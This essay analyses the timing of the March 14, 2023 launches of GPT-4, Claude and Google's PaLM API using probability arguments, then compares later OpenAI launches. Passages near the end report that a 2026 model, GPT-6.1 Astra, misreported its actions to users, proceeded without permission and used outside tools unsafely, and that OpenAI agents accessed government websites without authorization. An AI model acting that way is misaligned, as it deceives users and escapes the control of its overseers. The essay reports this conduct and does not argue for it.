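Some writers took the week's timing as evidence of a race. The marketing agency PMG, in *OpenAI’s GPT-4 is Here, Alongside More Breakthrough Gen AI Advancements* (2023), cited analysts who saw "attempted one-upmanship" in the successive announcements. But the companies could have ended up on the same Tuesday in several ways. The dates might have matched by chance in a crowded month. Anthropic and Google might have timed their news to GPT-4, or OpenAI might have timed GPT-4 to theirs. Or OpenAI might have chosen the day for a reason unrelated to either rival.

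### How likely was a match by chance?

March 2023 had 14 Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays. Suppose that each company avoided Mondays and Fridays and picked one of those 14 days at random. Claude would then have had a 1 in 14 chance, or about 7%, of sharing GPT-4's date. The chance that both Claude and the PaLM API would share it is 1/14 × 1/14 = 1/196, or about 0.5%.

The chance that at least two of the three would share a date is much higher, at about 20%. The second company could choose 13 of the 14 days without matching the first, and the third could then choose 12 without matching either. The chance that all three dates differ is therefore 13/14 × 12/14, or about 80%.

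The 0.5% figure makes the coincidence look more surprising than it was, because no one predicted that these three products would come out on the same day. People noticed the match afterward, and they would have noticed many others. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 a week later, on March 21, it would have shared the date with Bard. Google's announcements on March 14 and 21 alone gave a randomly chosen GPT-4 date a 2 in 14 chance of matching one of them. McKinsey's *Generative AI has been evolving at a rapid pace*, a timeline of the period, also lists a financial language model from Bloomberg on March 30, which raises the chance to 3 in 14, or 21%.

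People also commented on announcements that came a few days apart. Windows Central's *Google Workspace gets colossal AI boost with impressive new generative features* (2023) noted that Google's news "coincidentally" came two days before Microsoft's Office event. If Claude had come out on the Thursday of that week, writers would probably have made similar remarks about Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the same random model, Claude had a 20% chance of launching in the same week as GPT-4.

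Multiplying 1/14 by 1/14 also assumes that Google and Anthropic chose their dates separately. They may not have, since Google had invested in Anthropic and the two had recently announced a cloud-computing partnership. If they had agreed on a date, the chance that both would match GPT-4's launch date by luck would be 1 in 14 rather than 1 in 196. No published account describes such an agreement, but the possibility is a good reason not to rely on the 1 in 196 figure.

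### How much should the match change anyone's mind?

Even if two launches were unlikely to share a date by chance, deliberate timing may still be unlikely. Its probability also depends on how plausible it was before considering the shared date, and on how often it would put two launches on the same day. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, combines all three.

Considering only Claude's launch, suppose that someone who didn't yet know the dates thought there was a 20% chance that Anthropic or OpenAI had timed its launch to the other's. Suppose also that deliberate timing would produce an exact match only half the time, because a company might prefer to go a day early, as Google did when it announced Bard the day before Microsoft's search event.

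The chance of a match is one half with deliberate timing and 1 in 14 without it, so a match is seven times as likely if the timing was deliberate. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% probability) by 7 gives odds of 7 to 4, or a probability of about 64% that the timing was deliberate.

The 20% and the one half are invented to show the method, and the answer depends heavily on them. Starting at 5% would give 27%, and starting at 50% would give 88%. Some evidence supports a fairly high starting figure for Google. Fortune (2023) described a pattern in which Microsoft announced an AI feature and Google quickly matched it. Anthropic had no such record, and by Amodei's later account it had held Claude back in 2022 to avoid starting a race.

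The answer also depends on which days Claude could realistically have come out. The table varies only the range of possible days, keeping the 20% starting point and the one-half chance of a match under deliberate timing.

| Possible days for Claude's launch | Chance of matching GPT-4 by luck | Odds by which a match favors deliberate timing | Probability of deliberate timing after the match |
|---|---|---|---|
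| Any Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday from February to April | 1 in 38 | 19 to 1 | 83% |
| Any Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday in March | 1 in 14 | 7 to 1 | 64% |
| Any Tuesday in March | 1 in 4 | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| March 14 or 15 only | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 20% |

The bottom row assumes that Anthropic already had its own reason to launch early that week, such as getting its news out before Microsoft's event. The shared date would then be no evidence of deliberate timing. Nobody has reported that Anthropic had such a reason, but the row shows how much it could matter if the same outside factor influenced both companies' dates.

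The assumption that deliberate timing would produce a match half the time is also questionable. If Anthropic knew when GPT-4 was coming, it had a good reason to choose another day, because a small company's news could easily get lost when GPT-4 was bound to get most of the attention. Anthropic might instead have wanted to appear in the same articles as OpenAI, which it did. But if a company that knew the date would choose it only one time in seven, the match would favor deliberate timing by just 2 to 1, and the 20% would rise to 33%.

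The 64% doesn't show which company was reacting to the other, because a shared date is equally good evidence for both possibilities. If the original 20% consisted of a 15% chance that Anthropic had timed Claude to GPT-4 and a 5% chance that OpenAI had timed GPT-4 to Claude, the match would raise these to about 48% and 16%. Anthropic would still be three times as likely as OpenAI to have been the one reacting.

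### Who could have moved to whose date?

The time each company needed to prepare is more useful for judging which company reacted to which. It rules out the simplest explanation, that one company saw another's announcement that morning and rushed out its own.

According to BuzzFeed News, Google announced its news first, Anthropic followed hours later, and OpenAI came shortly after that. Bloomberg published its story about Claude, *New ChatGPT Challenger Emerges With 'Claude'* (Metz, 2023), at 9:00 a.m. Pacific time. By then Metz had interviewed Amodei, tried Claude through Quora's Poe app and asked an outside researcher to comment on one of its answers, so Anthropic must have been preparing the press for the launch before that morning. Publication exactly on the hour suggests that Anthropic may have agreed with Bloomberg when the story would run, though Metz does not mention an agreement.

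The earliest archived copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 page dates from 57 minutes after the Bloomberg story. OpenAI could not have put the launch together in that time. It published a 98-page technical report the same day, and several partners had products to announce. One of them, the legal software company Casetext, had been working with OpenAI for more than six months on an assistant for lawyers.

Khan Academy, an education nonprofit, took about as long. According to its timeline of Khanmigo, its AI tutor, it first saw the model that became GPT-4 in September 2022. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, its founder, Sal Khan, recalls seeing early GPT models in August. The nonprofit began building prototypes and red teaming with OpenAI in December, held a company-wide event in January to develop ideas, and announced Khanmigo with GPT-4 in March.

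These lead times show that OpenAI didn't put the launch together in response to Claude or the PaLM API. They are weaker evidence about the choice of day, because OpenAI could have had everything ready by March 10 and still moved the launch by a day or two after hearing about a rival's plans. It would have had to tell its partners, but their material was ready too.

OpenAI may have changed its launch date in response to a rival. After Microsoft Germany's chief technology officer, Andreas Braun, said on March 9 that GPT-4 was coming the following week, some people expected it on Thursday, March 16. *OpenAI Hints at Upcoming GPT-4 Large Language Model Release Date* (2023), an article in Voicebot, placed the official debut at Microsoft's event that day. If that was the original plan, OpenAI moved the launch forward by two days, and news of Google's or Anthropic's plans could have been the reason.

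However, Braun's quoted words gave only the week. Hahn (2023) reported the remark in *GPT-4 is coming next week*, from the event where Braun made it. Braun also said the new models would offer possibilities such as video, which GPT-4 lacked at launch, so he may not have known the details of OpenAI's plans. Microsoft would not comment on the date, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 reveal*. No participant has said that OpenAI ever planned to launch on the Thursday, so the idea that it moved the date is conjecture.

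Braun's remark gave rivals more to act on than anything publicly known about them gave OpenAI. From March 9, Anthropic and Google had reason to expect GPT-4 the following week, and each could have moved its own announcement by a few days. But the remark would not have led them to Tuesday, March 14, in particular. A company that wanted to share GPT-4's launch day and believed the press reports would have chosen Thursday. One that wanted to announce first, as Google may have, could have chosen Tuesday or Wednesday, and would have matched GPT-4's date only by accident.

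Android Authority's *Gmail and Docs are getting AI tools to help you write* (2023) described Google's announcement as an attempt to draw some attention away from Microsoft before it unveiled GPT-4. The headline of MediaPost's *Google Unveils Generative AI Capabilities In Gmail, Docs* also placed Google's news ahead of GPT-4's reported release. Both outlets were interpreting the timing from outside Google.

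Google had also committed to March before Braun spoke. On February 6, in *An important next step on our AI journey*, Google promised to start giving developers access to a language-model API "next month". It said the API would run on LaMDA at first, but the one it announced on March 14 used PaLM. The leak about GPT-4 may have influenced the day of Google's announcement, but it can't be why Google chose March.

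### What could OpenAI have known?

OpenAI could read the same post, so from early February it could expect Google to release a competing API in March. It could also expect Bard at about the same time, since Google had promised to open it more widely "in the coming weeks". Google gave no exact date for either. If OpenAI wanted to launch GPT-4 before Google's API, this public information was a reason to launch in February or early March rather than on March 14.

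OpenAI knew that Claude existed. According to TechCrunch, testers had begun describing it on Twitter in January, after an embargo on press coverage lifted. But this doesn't show that OpenAI knew the launch date, and it had acted on bad information about Anthropic before, when a false rumor led it to hurry ChatGPT out in November.

OpenAI might have learned more through private channels. Google had briefed reporters the day before its announcement, and journalists preparing stories often ask competitors for comment. Quora was a partner of both OpenAI and Anthropic and offered their models in its Poe app, so some of its employees may have known both dates. Both routes are plausible, but nobody has reported that anyone shared information about a launch date through either.

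Jake Heller, Casetext's chief executive, made the most direct statement that the companies knew about each other's plans. He told BuzzFeed News that the timing was no accident, because the companies "all got wind that each other was moving" and decided to act at the same time. Heller is a better witness than most because his company was launching a product with GPT-4, so he probably knew OpenAI's date in advance. But he did not say how he knew what Google or Anthropic had heard, or which of them had moved first. He was also talking about the whole week's announcements, including Microsoft's, and may have been giving his impression of the industry.

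Heller's remark that everyone was reacting to everyone makes it more likely that the crowded week was partly deliberate, but it does not show that OpenAI chose Tuesday because of Claude or the PaLM API. The remark could be true if Google and Anthropic had brought their news forward after hearing about GPT-4 while OpenAI kept to its own plan. Given what was public by March 9, if anyone reacted, it is more likely that Google and Anthropic reacted to OpenAI than the reverse.

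### Other reasons for the day

Microsoft's calendar is the best-documented influence on the week. In February, OnMSFT, a website that covers Microsoft, reported that the company tentatively planned to make an announcement about AI in its office software in March. Microsoft had settled on March 16 by March 6, when OnMSFT's *Microsoft to hold “Future of Work with AI” webcast event* (2023) gave the details from an invitation. Engadget's *Microsoft is holding a 'future of work' AI event on March 16th* named Nadella as one of the hosts.

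The March 16 date of Microsoft's event was public eight days before GPT-4 came out, and OpenAI probably knew it earlier. OpenAI and Google both had a reason to get their news out before the event, which could explain why both made announcements on March 14 even if neither knew the other's plans. Sources support the date of the event and Google's interest in competing with it, but it is still conjecture that OpenAI chose March 14 because of the event. The event explains Claude's date less well, because Anthropic was not announcing office software.

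Computing capacity is a weaker explanation for the date. OpenAI expected to be short of it at launch, and in June Fortune (2023) reported that the company was still short of chips and had not yet released the image input it had demonstrated in March. If OpenAI had waited for enough computers to meet demand, it would have launched much later. Instead, it launched in March and rationed access. It may have been waiting for a smaller amount of capacity that arrived early that month, but that is a guess.

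There is good evidence that OpenAI's partners needed time to prepare, but little evidence that OpenAI waited for any one of them. Khan Academy was still developing ideas in January, too early for a launch that month. According to OpenAI, Khan Academy was ready by March to offer only a pilot with a waitlist. Kahn reported that OpenAI also held back image input, which it was still testing with Be My Eyes, an app for people with impaired vision. OpenAI was evidently willing to launch before some partners' products were finished. The partners' work helps explain why GPT-4 launched in early 2023, but not why it launched on March 14 rather than a week earlier or later.

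Some online commentators have suggested that the date was a playful reference to Pi Day, which falls on March 14 because Americans write the date as 3/14 and pi begins 3.14. The reference might have appealed to a company full of programmers and mathematicians. If OpenAI and Anthropic both liked the idea, they could have chosen the same day without knowing each other's plans. Nobody at either company is known to have given this reason, so it is also conjecture.

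Pi Day seems persuasive as an explanation because it picks out the exact date, which most of the others do not, but how much the date supports it depends on how OpenAI would otherwise have chosen. Suppose that, before knowing the launch date, someone saw a 2% chance that OpenAI would deliberately choose Pi Day. If OpenAI would otherwise have picked at random from the 14 midweek days in March, learning that it launched on the 14th would raise that chance to about 22%. If it would otherwise have picked either the Tuesday or the Wednesday before Microsoft's event, the chance would rise only to about 4%, because OpenAI was already as likely as not to launch on Pi Day.

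## How does GPT-4 compare with launches whose timing is better documented?

Nobody who helped choose March 14 has publicly explained the choice, so most explanations rely on how close the date was to other events. OpenAI's later launches are better documented. Employees have described what they had to do to meet a launch date, executives have answered questions about why a model came out in a particular week, and in 2026 OpenAI called off a launch and explained why.

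### GPT-4o in May 2024

OpenAI built GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, to run ChatGPT. OpenAI's leaders chose a May 2024 launch date before the safety team had finished testing the model. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in a story carried by the Sun Journal, that some members of the team felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet that date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

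The tests were part of a new procedure, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in December 2023 and later described as a guide to releasing its most advanced models safely (OpenAI, 2025). The framework covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone cause many deaths. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply it. Testers fit the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

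A member of the preparedness team who defended the work told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed". He had realized by April that time would be short, and had agreed on a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks, booked human evaluators in several cities, and warned OpenAI's internal safety advisers that they would have little time to study the results.

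The fallback plan is better evidence than the party that the date was fixed. Under that plan, a bad test result would have changed which version OpenAI released, but probably not when. The person who described the plan was also defending the process and had no obvious reason to make the date sound more rigid than it was.

OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said the company had tested the model extensively and held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. These included the voice feature, which was postponed to the fall, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. Held's reply is compatible with the employees' account of the date, because OpenAI could have chosen the launch day first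 and still run every test it planned.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI hurried to launch GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI introduced the model on May 13, 2024, and the conference began the next day. No one has reported a similar motive for launching GPT-4 two days before Microsoft's Office event.

Most of the people who described the GPT-4o launch were anonymous, as were Roose's sources on ChatGPT. But they were recalling recent events. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) covered the Post's story on July 12, two months after the launch. The sources also described specific arrangements, and OpenAI did not deny the main ones.

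### GPT-5.2 in December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025, and it outperformed competing models on many industry tests. On December 1, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red", the term Google's leaders had reportedly used three years earlier after ChatGPT came out. He called it "a critical time for ChatGPT", according to Information Age (2025), and told staff to concentrate on improving the chatbot. To free up time, OpenAI delayed work on advertising, on AI agents for shopping and health, and on a service that would send users personalized content each morning.

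Altman also told staff that OpenAI would release a new model the following week and that it outperformed Gemini 3 in the company's own tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman declares ‘code red’ to improve ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI released the model, GPT-5.2, on December 11, ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1.

These dates make GPT-5.2 look like a reaction to Google. A report published before the launch, quoted in Feedbagel's *OpenAI to Release GPT-5.2 Next Week in Response to Google's Gemini 3*, cited people with knowledge of OpenAI's plans who said the company intended the model as its "first response" to Gemini 3.

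OpenAI's executives denied that the code red determined the release date. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, told reporters that it had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Max Schwarzer, who led the later stages of the model's training, said, "This specific week we talked about many months ago," according to VentureBeat.

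OpenAI also said that outside customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for "several weeks". Kahn pointed out that this would mean OpenAI had completed the model before Altman declared the code red. This is good evidence that OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.2 in response to the memo, which it could hardly have done in ten days anyway, but weaker evidence that Google didn't influence the release date. Gemini 3 came out between three and four weeks before GPT-5.2, so the customers may have started testing after Google's release. Even if OpenAI had finished the model earlier, it could still have moved the launch by a week or two because of Google.

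The denial therefore depends mostly on Schwarzer's statement. He was in a position to know, but he spoke at a press briefing where OpenAI wanted to avoid looking panicked. A planning document from before mid-November that scheduled the launch for the week of December 8 would show he was right, but OpenAI has not published one.

Some employees reportedly asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.2 so that they could improve it further, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. This doesn't mean they thought the model was unsafe, and no one has reported that it failed a safety test. Simo denied that OpenAI had rushed the release and said the model was safer than its predecessors, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025).

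GPT-5.2's timing is better documented than GPT-4's, even though the participants disagree about it. Reporters asked specifically about the week of the launch, and two executives answered on the record. When Kahn asked Sutskever about GPT-4's release in 2023, Sutskever talked about whether the model was fit to release. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have said when the company settled on the week of March 14, a claim that could be checked against a message or a calendar.

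### GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026. On September 28, it called off the launch because its researchers had found problems during internal testing, according to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

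Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It would proceed with a task without asking for permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. These were failures of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want it to do.

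News organizations differed over how final the decision was. The Associated Press story published by NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), called it a delay, whereas Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. Either way, the model would not launch in October as planned, and a named official had explained which tests it did badly on.

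OpenAI had good reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which makes it easier to believe that the company cancelled the release over safety concerns. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI's annual developer conference, which would have been a convenient time to promote a new model, began the day after news of the cancellation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

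OpenAI was also under outside pressure. It had recently disclosed that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization, and had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Without that pressure, the same test results might have bothered OpenAI less. But the pressure was about roughly the same behavior the tests had found, so it isn't a separate explanation for the cancellation.

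Jain compared the model with its predecessor. If OpenAI judged GPT-4 the same way, the comparison would not have delayed its release, because GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the safety measures OpenAI highlighted.

OpenAI had also slowed the launch of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, that summer. After internal evaluations, the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities and expanded safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level might find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, at first to a limited set of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The original launch date is not public, so the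 length of the delay is unknown.

### Four questions about a launch date

The later launches suggest four questions to ask about GPT-4:

1. Did OpenAI fix the date before testing ended?
2. Do insiders name a rival's event or release as a reason for the date?
3. Did OpenAI shorten the testing to meet the date?
4. Did a failed test ever move the date?

| Launch | Date fixed before testing ended? | Insiders name a rival's event or release? | Testing shortened? | Failed test moved the date? |
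|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Probably, at least the week | No one at OpenAI has | Not known | Not known |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Yes | Yes, Google's conference, according to the Wall Street Journal | Yes, squeezed into a week; OpenAI denies cutting corners | No; the fallback was an earlier version |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Yes, if the week was chosen months ahead, as OpenAI said | Yes, Gemini 3, but executives deny it | Not known | Not known |
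| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not known | Not known | No, OpenAI added tests | Yes, a worrying result delayed it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | Yes, at least the month | Not known | Not known | Yes, OpenAI called off the launch |

Setting a launch date before testing ends doesn't by itself show haste, since any company that has to prepare customers, staff and computers will probably pick a date before the last test is done. OpenAI had target dates for both GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra, and it abandoned one of them. It seems to have chosen GPT-4's date before testing ended too, because the launch week was public a day before the last safety test with a known date. In this respect GPT-4 resembles GPT-6.1 Astra as much as it does GPT-4o.

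Whether OpenAI shortened the testing is more informative, because it shows whether the company cut tests to meet a launch date or set the date around the tests. GPT-4's safety work lasted more than six months, far longer than the week reported for GPT-4o, but the two periods are not quite comparable. The week covered one set of tests on a nearly finished model, while the six months included training, red teaming and repairs. There is no account of how long OpenAI meant to spend on GPT-4's final tests or how long it actually spent, so they could have been rushed even though the whole project was long.

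Casetext's Jake Heller has come closest to naming a rival's plans as a reason for GPT-4's date, with his remark that the companies had all heard about each other's moves. The Journal's report about GPT-4o was much more specific, naming both the rival and the event that OpenAI wanted to launch before.

A failed test that delayed GPT-4's launch would be the best evidence for the safety explanation. Suppose OpenAI had aimed for February, found in January that the model still helped people make weapons, and postponed the launch until a retrained version passed. Safety would then largely explain the March 14 date, even if the company picked the exact day for convenience. Nothing in the public record shows that this happened, or rules it out.

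### Why the later launches can't fill the gaps

The later launches are not a reliable guide to the unanswered questions about GPT-4, because they support different conclusions and OpenAI changed a great deal between them. If OpenAI squeezed its tests in 2024 to get ahead of Google, it may have done the same in 2023. But one could equally use GPT-6.1 Astra to argue that OpenAI would have stopped GPT-4 if it had failed a test.

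OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* did not exist when the company released GPT-4. In a later version of the framework, OpenAI committed not to release a model with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the associated risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice. Written rules like these make it easier to tell whether a model has failed to meet them. The Deployment Safety Board existed in 2023, but the conditions it applied to GPT-4 are not public.

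Release schedules also changed. OpenAI spent most of 2022 working toward GPT-4, but it released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 within a month of each other. Simo told reporters that the company worked on several versions of its models at a time. A company with another model on the way can drop one more easily and may have less reason to hurry any particular one. The tests changed too. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to continue without permission mattered because the model was meant to complete long tasks by itself, while most people used GPT-4 to get written answers.

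Two former employees made complaints that might cover 2023. William Saunders, a research engineer who left in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. The Post did not say which products he meant, but he resigned before the GPT-4o launch, so he was probably talking about earlier ones, possibly including GPT-4. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team with Sutskever, resigned days after GPT-4o came out and wrote that "over the past years" safety had taken a backseat to "shiny products". Both complaints are reasons to take seriously the possibility that GPT-4 was rushed, but neither is about its launch date.

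More people have spoken about the later launches, partly because they had more reason to. By 2024, OpenAI had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House and published its own testing procedure, so employees who saw compressed testing could say the company might be breaking a promise. Compressed testing in March 2023 would have broken no published rule, and staff might not have thought it worth telling a reporter. Confidentiality agreements may also have kept people quiet. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from such agreements so they could warn the public about risks.
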